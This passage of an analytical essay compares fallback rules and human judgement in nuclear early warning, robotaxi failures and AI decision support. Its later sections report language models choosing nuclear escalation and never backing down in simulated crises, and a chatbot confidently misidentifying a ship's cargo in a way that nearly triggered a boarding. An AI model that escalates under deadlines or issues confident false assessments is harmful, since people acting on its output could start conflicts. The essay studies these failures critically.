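At 5 a.m. in Omaha, lights on a board in SAC's underground headquarters showed that something had gone wrong with the BMEWS radars. The officers knew that an enemy might begin a war by destroying these radars. They told SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to reach the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but the lines were dead. An attack seemed unlikely because American intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations, although the Berlin crisis was at its height. But a fault also seemed unlikely, because SAC had several circuits that in theory could not all fail together.

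Missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic. Power used a red telephone connected to every SAC base to order the alert bombers, already loaded with hydrogen bombs, to taxi to the runways. Meanwhile his staff checked their own equipment for a defect. The lines came back after a little over four minutes, and it was soon clear that nobody had attacked. SAC let the bombers continue to the runways as a precaution. Half the bomber force was ready to take off 12½ minutes after Power's order, and he then returned it to routine alert.

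The backup lines all met at a single point, which Fryklund describes as an apparent design mistake. The Pentagon refused to say what had gone wrong there, and later accounts disagree. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, blames an overheated motor at a Colorado relay station in its list of nuclear mishaps. The blog Disaster-Wise (2014) blames a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay near Colorado Springs. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, blames an AT&T switch.

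The overheated motor is the best-supported explanation, because the list follows Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* where sources differ, and Sagan cites original documents. The list isn't reliable on everything, though. According to it, SAC lost contact with three radar stations, but the third, in England, did not start operating until 1963. The accounts may also be compatible, since a technician's mistake could have made a motor overheat at a telephone company's relay station. All of them place the fault at a single point in Colorado.

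SAC lost contact with the radars and NORAD at the same time because of how the network was laid out. By then both of Thule's routes to Colorado Springs were working, but according to Ray, a NORAD computer there processed the data before sending it on to Omaha. A break between Colorado and Omaha therefore cut SAC off from both, however many routes led into Colorado. That one fault gave SAC's officers what looked like two signs of an attack, a radar failure and dead telephone lines.

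Officials already knew about the weakness in general terms. In February 1961, according to Wainstein and colleagues, Robert McNamara reported to the White House that communications between key headquarters were concentrated and vulnerable. McNamara was worried about missiles, but a single motor failure could also cut lines that were so concentrated.

### Treating silence as an attack

Power's order guarded against a missed attack, since bombers on a runway could leave before missiles landed. But it made a false alarm more dangerous. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how an alarm could escalate. One side raises its readiness while it checks the warning, the other side detects this and responds, and the response seems to confirm the original alarm.

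Governments expect each other to notice alerts. In October 1973 American officials raised the alert level to warn the Soviet Union not to intervene in the fighting between Egypt and Israel. The next day, mechanics repairing a klaxon at a base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm, and B-52 crews started their engines before the duty officer recalled them. A Soviet observer who noticed the engines starting might have taken it for a further warning. Fryklund reports no Soviet reaction to the 1961 alert, which was probably too short to provoke one.

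The formula for the launch threshold, *F* / (*F* + *M*), also works for alerts if the losses are redefined. Let *F* be the harm from an unnecessary alert, and *M* the extra loss if the attack is real and the bombers are still parked. On a quiet day an unnecessary alert does little harm. If *F* is 1 and *M* is 1,000, SAC should alert the bombers whenever the chance of attack exceeds 0.1 per cent. In a crisis, when each side is watching for signs of war, *F* might be 100, which raises the threshold to 9 per cent. But silence from the radars is also more likely to mean an attack during a crisis. A crisis therefore strengthens the case both for and against an alert, so neither "alert" nor "wait" is always the cautious rule.

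Commanders can lower *F* by choosing a smaller step. Fryklund points out that if Power had ordered the bombers to take off, almost all of them could have been on their way. They would still have turned back under positive control, but bombers in the air are more alarming than bombers taxiing.

Decision time is short, and protective steps tend to begin before anyone knows the cause. During the solar storm of May 1967, officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) had less than 30 minutes to decide whether the interference was natural, according to National Geographic. CBS News reports that SAC was readying more aircraft while forecasters were still arguing that the sun was the cause.

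Designers can make the choice easier by giving lost signals a separate status. In the Bomb Alarm System, which the United States was installing in 1961 to report nuclear explosions, green meant that a sensor was working, red meant that it had detected the flash of an explosion, and yellow meant that it had stopped reporting for some other reason. A dead line would therefore appear as missing information, and a command post could treat it as a reason to check other sources.

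A power cut across the north-eastern United States tested the system in November 1965. Every alarm in the area should have turned yellow. Two, in different cities, turned red because of errors in their circuits, so the display looked as if nuclear explosions had caused the power cut. The Office of Emergency Planning's command centre went on full alert, though the military apparently did not. The three colours were a good idea, but how reliably they distinguished a lost signal from an explosion depended on the wiring.

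Staff also need another way to reach the sensors. They had one in June 1980, when the sensors' own data showed that the failed chip's missile counts were false. In 1961 the fault cut off the sensors themselves. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list, SAC radioed a B-52 on patrol near Thule, whose crew contacted the radar station and reported that there had been no attack. Fryklund doesn't mention the bomber, so the crew's report may not have arrived before the lines came back.

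On 21 January 1968 a B-52 on airborne alert caught fire near Thule and crashed on the sea ice seven miles offshore. NORAD then had three links with the station: direct radio, a bomb alarm, and radio relayed by the patrolling B-52. The conventional explosives in the plane's nuclear weapons went off without causing a nuclear explosion. If they had caused one, the bomb alarm would have turned red and both radio links would have gone dead, as in an attack on the base. The patrol could therefore have caused a much worse alarm than the one in 1961, which a similar patrol may have settled.

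### Events that match the wrong rule

A rule for lost signals works only if someone notices the loss, and a default for unknown events works only if the system finds that no specific rule matches. In 1960, the radar at Thule picked up echoes from the moon that matched a rule for threats, and the alarm went to its highest level. A sensible default, such as "if the object is of no known kind, telephone an observatory", would not have run, because the program had already classified the echoes as a threat.

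People make the same kind of error. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the area. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and they were starting down the runway when a car from the command centre stopped them. A rule for unidentified animals would not have helped, because the guard thought he knew what he was looking at.

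The default of not launching largely avoids this problem because it applies from the start, so nobody has to recognise the moon as something new. An event can still override the default if it meets the conditions for a confirmed attack, so the checks for confirming an attack have to catch events that only look like one. The table shows what the main checks have caught and what each would miss.

| Check | What it caught | What it would miss |
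|---|---|---|
| Ask a second sensor | Test data on NORAD's screens, 1979 | Any event that misleads both sensors, or happens while one is off |
| Ask whether the details fit an attack | The false missile counts of June 1980, which made no sense as a pattern | A realistic simulation; also a real attack that takes an odd form |
| Look for a predicted point of impact | The moonrise, 1960 | A falling rocket body that produces a prediction |
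| Wait for the predicted explosion | A false alarm at Moorestown, 1962 | No false missile, but the warning time is gone |

The Moorestown alarm came on 28 October 1962, as the Cuban crisis was ending. Operators at this New Jersey radar station were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. They became confused and told NORAD to expect an impact 18 miles west of Tampa at 9.02 a.m. Because the alarm had a predicted point of impact, the check that identified the moon as a false alarm would not have caught this one. The overlapping radars that should have confirmed or contradicted the report were not operating. Nothing exploded at the predicted time, and the operators explained their mistake.

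That afternoon a newly opened radar station at Laredo mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not contradict it. When a second sensor reports nothing, it may have detected nothing, or its operators may not have been asked the right question. A rule that requires sensors to agree has to distinguish between these cases.

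The same people can also control both a warning and the source used to check it. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA, was to signal an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls a minute apart, blowing into the receiver without speaking, and then leaving details at a hiding place in Moscow. The CIA received calls matching this code on 2 November 1962. The KGB had arrested Penkovsky eleven days earlier, and it arrested another agent who went to check the hiding place.

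The lack of an impact prediction in 1960 was also weaker evidence against an attack than it seems. Thule still lacked the tracking radar, which, as Ray explains, was meant to supply the data for predicting where missiles would land. The search radars alone could support a rough estimate, but even a real missile might not have produced a prediction that October. NORAD's staff were right about the moon, but the same reasoning could have led them to dismiss an attack.

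Each check relies on someone's idea of what an attack would look like, so stricter checks will miss some unusual attacks. If a country's forces can survive an attack, that risk is bearable when deciding whether to launch, but it is harder to accept when deciding whether to move bombers off a base that may be a target.

### A robotaxi that pulled over

Conservative defaults are better documented for driverless taxis than for missile warning, because the cars record what their sensors detect and the companies have to answer to regulators. When a driverless taxi can no longer drive normally, it goes to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping out of the way of traffic.

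On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company that General Motors mostly owned. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her underneath. Cruise (2024) filed its own investigation with the state regulator, together with an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise had an interest in the result, but Exponent worked from the robotaxi's recordings and concluded that a software error caused the dragging.

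1. The robotaxi hit the woman at about 18.6 mph. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too.
2. The software had to work out where on the car the collision had happened. Just before impact, the laser sensors could see only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software classified a frontal collision as a side collision.
3. For a frontal collision like this, the rule was an emergency stop. For a side collision, it was to pull over in the outermost lane.
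4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in Cruise's map led the software to treat the position as unacceptable.
5. The car moved off again almost as soon as it had stopped. It travelled about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.
6. One rear wheel was turning differently from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car, which came to rest nearly nine seconds after the impact.

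Pulling over is a reasonable default after a minor collision, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another. It was dangerous here because the software had one fact about the event wrong. A fallback has to be safe in events its designer did not foresee, but the designer can check this only for the events on the list.

Cruise's software already had a cautious default for unidentified objects. After a collision, it treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as if it might be a person, so Exponent found that the car's trouble in recognising the pedestrian made no difference to its response. The software was wrong about her position, and Cruise had no similar default for an uncertain position. As with the moon, the software produced a definite answer, so a rule for doubtful cases would not have applied.

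The rule about wheels gives the main reply some support. It stopped the car without identifying the woman, because dragging her affected the wheels in a way that the software could register as a fault. But it acted too late to prevent the dragging, and if she had been in a different position under the car, the wheels might have turned normally.

Cruise said the accident was the first in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles. Over that distance, its cars had followed the pullover rule many times in ordinary events, but presumably never with a person trapped underneath.

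### When every car stops at once

An obvious fix is for the car to stop and wait until a person has checked. Waymo, another robotaxi company, had a rule of this kind for traffic lights without power. Its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm before crossing.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation led to a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's product director told the city's supervisors that the cars coped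 early on but ran into difficulties as the blackout continued into the evening.

The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered the emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. SFCTA also counts over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 1,000 Waymo cars that Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports in the city. The authority may have counted stalls instead of cars.

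Waymo told the state regulator only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That is consistent with the three instances in the city's account, but someone can die if an ambulance is 40 minutes late.

Each car's decision to wait was reasonable on its own, but the number of cars waiting caused trouble. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each of which needs help 1 per cent of the time, and 20 remote operators who take a minute to handle each request. On average, 10 cars need help at once. If the cars need help independently of one another, more than 20 will need it at once less than one time in 500, so the operators will nearly always keep up.

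If a blackout produces 30 requests a minute for an hour and the operators clear 20 a minute, 600 cars will be waiting at the end of the hour, and the last will wait half an hour. The calculation that made 20 operators look sufficient was based on the assumption that cars would get into difficulty independently. Marsh made the same assumption about false alarms from satellites and radars.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes about automated driving for Stanford CIS, noticed that some of Waymo's stationary cars were also blocking others, so staff might need to free them in a particular order. He thinks this is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A fallback must still work when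 every unit uses it at once, and both are right that testing cars one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

Waymo has since changed the rule. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, after which the cars can cross dark junctions without asking first. This should help in the next power cut, but less in an earthquake or a flood, which might leave hundreds of cars unsure for some other reason. The message also has to reach the cars, and the blackout of December 2025 knocked out mobile phone networks too.

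SAC's alert of 1961 did poorly by the same standard. Each backup line was a reasonable fallback if another failed, but they all failed together. Bombers at bases around the world then moved on a single order. Half the bomber force sending its crews to the runway looks like preparation for war, whereas one base doing so might pass for a drill.

Holding fire works much better on a large scale, because a thousand missile crews can do it as easily as one, without spare telephone lines or remote staff. Calling a conference is more like Waymo's confirmation check. It works well for one strange alarm, but the same few duty officers have to handle every alarm, and a solar storm or an international crisis can produce several within minutes.

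## Whether people or AI systems judge unforeseen events better than rules do

The duty officers in a conference must settle whatever the rules leave open. Premise 4 is that judgement in the moment handles unforeseen events better than rules do. Writers who defend this premise usually cite a 1983 Soviet false alarm, in which an officer decided that his computer was wrong.

### Five launches from Montana

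In December 1982 the Soviet Union put its Oko early-warning satellites into service. The satellites watched the American missile fields from the side, along the edge of the earth, so that a rising missile would show up against black space. The low angle was also a precaution against sunlight reflected from clouds or snow, because the long path through the air would absorb much of that light before it reached the satellites.

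Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, one of these satellites, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. A line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have reached the sun. The probable cause of the alarm, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger*, was high cloud above the base. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight like a lake at sunset. The clouds were high enough that there was little air to absorb the light. The viewing angle meant to keep sunlight out of the sensors therefore let in far more than usual.

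The software reported one launch, then more, until the total reached five. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the most careful reconstruction of what followed. The crew on duty, under Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov concluded that the alarm was false.

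In the popular version, Petrov then broke the rules by keeping the alarm to himself. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes a risky decision not to alert his superiors. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, makes a stronger claim in a 2026 article in the journal Survival, which the Russian-language news outlet RTVI summarises. He writes that procedure required Petrov to report the launches, and that his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a strike if he had.

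Podvig's account is more convincing. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov told the command post above him that he judged it false. This fits Petrov's recollections, which suggest that the General Staff was calling him for more information. His centre's job was to validate satellite warnings, so declaring one false was part of his duties, although he seems to have been under pressure to act on the warning.

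Podvig also finds no evidence that anyone above Petrov was ready to treat the alarm as real. If they had been, their most serious step would have been a "preliminary command", which lets the communication lines carry a launch order but does not order a launch. The General Staff would then normally have waited to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The Soviet record consists mostly of memoirs and interviews, so he could be wrong, but nothing in it shows that only Petrov's judgement prevented a war.

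### What Petrov knew that the program did not

Petrov was unusually well placed to doubt the alarm. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time fine-tuning the software of the warning system, which had entered service before it was fully ready.

| What Petrov relied on | Could the program have used it? | When it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite's picture showed no launch | Possibly, since the picture came from the same satellite | If something hid a real plume from the sensors |
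| A surprise attack was unlikely | No, this came from his knowledge of politics | In a surprise attack |
| The United States would not attack with only a few missiles | Yes, as a minimum number of launches | In a small strike on the leadership |
| The system was new and had given false alarms | Only if engineers had estimated its error rate | If a real attack came in its first year |

Petrov's most famous reason for doubting the alarm was the small number of missiles. Forden quotes him as saying that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles". Petrov had heard repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, so he was applying a rule that someone else had supplied in advance and that a programmer could have put in the software. Turner's imagined warning system, for example, needs eleven apparent launches before it gives any warning. Whether the rule worked also depended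 on the weather over Montana, because more glinting cloud could have produced a larger count of apparent launches. Forden thinks that hundreds of reported launches might have led the Soviet Union to fire.

His doubts about the system are better evidence for premise 4. He knew how the software worked internally, and nobody had to tell him in advance that this would matter for an alarm near the equinox.

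Even so, Petrov did better than one detection program, not better than every possible rule. A rule requiring radar confirmation before treating a satellite alarm as an attack would also have given the right verdict, since there were no warheads for the radars to detect. The Soviet procedure was even more cautious, if Podvig is right that it normally waited for explosions. The 1983 alarm supports premise 4 as a case against trusting a detector alone, but it doesn't show that people judge better than a conservative default rule.

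### Counting the officers who went along

Petrov's success is weak evidence of how well officers judge unforeseen events. At 95 per cent confidence, a single success excludes only the possibility that officers in his position are right less than 5 per cent of the time. People also retell the story because it ended well, so it is not a random sample.

In other cases, staff acted on a false alarm for at least a few minutes. Fighters took off in November 1979, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft in June 1980. According to Forden, the crews who controlled Minuteman missiles, which are American ICBMs, received a preliminary warning of attack in both alarms. The officers who rejected these alarms could compare the display with the sensors' own data, while the pilots and missile crews had only the warning, so the two groups may have had equally good judgement.

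People also cause false alarms. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar station in the Far East wanted to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and the training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. An army command post cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

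A fault in the mid-1970s gives a better measure of judgement because it tested about thirty command centres at once. All of them received an automatically generated order to go on combat alert, which standard procedure required them to obey. One centre put its unit on alert, but the rest recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it, so the officers clearly did better than the rule.

Their success rate was about 97 per cent, which is impressive for one officer but less so for thirty. If each centre has a one-in-thirty chance of obeying a false order, and the centres decide independently, the chance that at least one obeys is

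1 − (29/30)³⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

That is tolerable for an alert, which a commander can cancel, but not for a launch.

The test also covered only one kind of error, so nobody knows how many of the twenty-nine centres would have ignored a genuine order. Podvig thinks Soviet officers dismissed malfunctions partly because they knew their equipment was unreliable, and partly because they expected any nuclear war to follow a long crisis. An officer with those beliefs will reject most false alarms but may also reject a real warning. The second belief no longer helps officers recognise false alarms once a crisis has begun, and Podvig considers hostility between the United States and Russia more intense now than at any time since 1962.

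### People also work from partial models

Smith applied his argument about models to people too. A person reasons from a simplified picture that leaves things out, so someone with only seconds to decide is in little better position than a program. Petrov's belief about how wars begin was a model of this kind. People usually improve their models by looking again, asking someone or waiting for another report. NORAD's staff did all three, but each takes time.

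When officers must decide quickly, it also matters how often they would overrule a rule that was right. Schauer, in defending rules, asks whether officers with that power would make fewer mistakes across all the alarms they meet. We cannot tell from the record, because every known alarm was false.

Accurate information may not be enough for good judgement either. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argue that current AI can lead to nuclear war by amplifying ordinary human weaknesses. One is psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment they describe, nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000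 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the war. In a separate group told it would kill 2 million, 27.6 per cent did.

The respondents then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using either rose to 40 per cent, mostly because the smaller one now looked moderate. The respondents were members of the public, and they were choosing a response rather than judging whether an alarm was real. But a president also chooses from a prepared list, and the result suggests that the options on the list can change the choice even when every figure is correct.

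### Whether a trained model is a rule written in advance

AI systems might judge unforeseen events without tiring or panicking, but it is unclear whether the objection to rules also applies to them. A modern AI model is a very large formula whose numbers, or parameters, come from training on examples. Developers usually fix the parameters before people use the model. If θ stands for the parameters and *s* for a signal, the model is a function *r*_θ(*s*) that turns any signal into an output.

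A trained AI model with parameters θ is a rule fixed in advance, by the definition used for warning rules, and it is total, meaning that it gives an output for every possible input. Like other warning rules, it can respond only to its readings, so if a missile attack and a simulation produce exactly the same signal, no amount of training will find values of θ that distinguish them.

The premise that a rule is right only where its writers drew the distinctions that matter applies less well to trained models, because nobody lists the cases they handle. For example, a model trained on many missile tracks might have classified the moon over Thule as harmless because it moved too slowly, even if no engineer had thought of the moon. But it might also have labeled the moon a missile with high confidence, since models can assign high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training.

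A language model is less like a checklist because its input can include anything that people can put into words. For example, a forecaster's report of a recent solar flare can change the model's verdict without changing its parameters. If the model can also send questions to the radar sites, it can get information that the first signal lacked, as an officer with a telephone can. The model is then fixed in advance in roughly the sense that an officer's training is fixed before a shift begins.

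If the thirty Soviet command centres had relied on identical copies of one AI model, and all had received the same false order, probably either all or none of them would have obeyed, whereas officers could have reached different decisions. The average number of mistakes might be lower than with officers, but in the worst case every centre would make the same mistake at once.

Models are also hard to inspect. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is correct. Officers' minds are hard to inspect too, but Petrov could tell his superiors which facts he was relying on, and they could check those facts. A language model can also list reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced its answer.

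### Unfamiliar games and simulated wars

Orlando argues that the slightest departure from standard procedure can paralyse or fool an AI system. He cites CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and GPT-4's inability to explain its thinking. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and his claim is much too broad for newer models.

The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the goal and rules by trial and error. People can solve every game. The best AI models scored below 1 per cent when the test came out, but newer ones have done much better.

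So current models can work out some situations that nobody described to them. This is weak evidence of how they would do at missile warning, where a person or AI system would have no practice moves and would see the result of only one choice. The games' designers also made sure that each game reveals enough to solve it, but a moonrise and a missile may produce the same readings. An enemy might also disguise an attack, whereas nobody designs the games to look like other games.

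An AI model for nuclear warning would also have to work on data unlike its training data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to showing that AI is safe for nuclear decisions. Engineers have thousands of peacetime tracks but no recording of a nuclear attack, so they would have to rely on simulations, which would omit anything their designers overlooked.

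Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* describes a King's College London study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Models made nuclear threats or signals in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games and GPT-5.2 in 79 per cent, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or surrender. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

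A critic of the study objects in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that the accidents the researchers added to the games could only escalate a crisis, never calm it, and happened only after the players had reached nuclear levels. That makes the escalation figures too high to apply to real crises, but it does not explain why no model ever backed down. These models are older than those with the best ARC-AGI-3 scores, and the games measured how they responded to an opponent, not whether they could recognise a false alarm. The effect of deadlines is still worrying, because a deadline is the main reason for wanting a machine to decide.

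### AI in nuclear warning by late 2026

Governments publish little about AI in their warning systems. ICAN, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, states in *AI and the absurdity of nuclear deterrence* (2026) that militaries already use AI to identify missile launches and analyse sensor data. It also states that no government or strategist advocates putting AI in charge of launch decisions. The claim about strategists is too strong, because Orlando refers to experts who have argued for an AI version of the Soviet Dead Hand.

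The documented American projects are narrower. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. According to Agahi, the software estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also suggests that AI could detect faulty sensors, although a simple rule comparing the displayed counts with the sensors' feed would have exposed the failed chip of 1980.

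None of this shows that AI already decides which warnings are genuine. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning and intelligence analysis in the Pentagon's use of AI.

The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, and Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi stated that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House calls this an agreement and wants other nuclear states to join it. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call it an agreement, only a sign that both countries have the same intent. Neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping to the statement, because each keeps its military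 use of AI secret.

The American promise covers the warning stage, because it includes actions that inform the president's decision. The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. A system could comply with that statement and still have no one in Petrov's position, since he assessed a warning and had no part in launch decisions.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who helped with the 2022 policy, told ChinaTalk that AI should be used throughout nuclear command systems and would greatly improve early warning, as long as the president alone decides on a launch. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that human control is not enough if leaders depend on AI assessments or have so little time that they must rely on them. NTI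 wants every nuclear state to carry out independent, periodic reviews of its nuclear systems that cover AI, and warns that these reviews can no longer assume that engineers can adequately test the technology.

Better detection could prevent false alarms, as McGuire argues, but a president who sees only an AI summary has little to base a judgement on, as NTI points out. Using AI as an additional source of evidence would address both points, provided officers can still reach the sensors without it. Officers used the raw data during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and they would lose that check if AI replaced their direct access.

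Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards that restrain leaders even when they feel pressure from AI output to act. In their example, AI correctly detects missile launchers moving during an exercise, and a worried official thinks the movement may be preparation for an attack. More accurate detection would not prevent this mistake.

Orlando accepts AI for data analysis and intelligence but not for launch decisions, where he concludes it would not improve security and would risk catastrophe. He doubts that anyone could guarantee compliance with a ban, and suggests that the suspicion of automatic retaliation may itself deter attackers. That deterrent effect would need only the suspicion, so it is not a reason to build such a system.

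### The report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that flawed intelligence had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the most detailed account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the result as an official intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and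 found the error. One source said the incident "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the cargo was, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

People stopped the operation, which supports premise 4. They did so by going back to the evidence behind the report, as NORAD's staff did with the sensor data in 1979. But an analyst had accepted the chatbot's answer, and others had acted on the report until shortly before the interception. Nobody has explained publicly why officials took a second look, so we cannot know whether they would do so next time. They also had far longer than the few minutes a missile warning allows.

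Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford and was an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always passed on claims without explaining where they came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about the source. The official format made this worse, because readers had learned to trust it. Test data seemed credible for the same reason in 1979, when it appeared on NORAD's live display.

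Keating considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much and to overlook problems that the system has not flagged. This bias can cancel the benefit of a better tool. Suppose a poor tool gets 10 per cent of reports wrong, and a wary checker catches nine errors in ten. After checking, 1 per cent of reports are still wrong. A better tool gets only 2 per cent wrong, but its users come to trust it and catch only two errors in ten, so 1.6 per cent of reports are still wrong. These invented figures show why an AI system's accuracy alone is not enough to judge how safe it is in use. Soviet officers were wary of their equipment because it often failed.

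Officials told CNN that the US government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. A rule written in advance, such as a standing order requiring a second analyst to read the original cargo documents before any aircraft takes off, would probably have exposed the chatbot's misidentification of the cargo even if nobody had foreseen that error.
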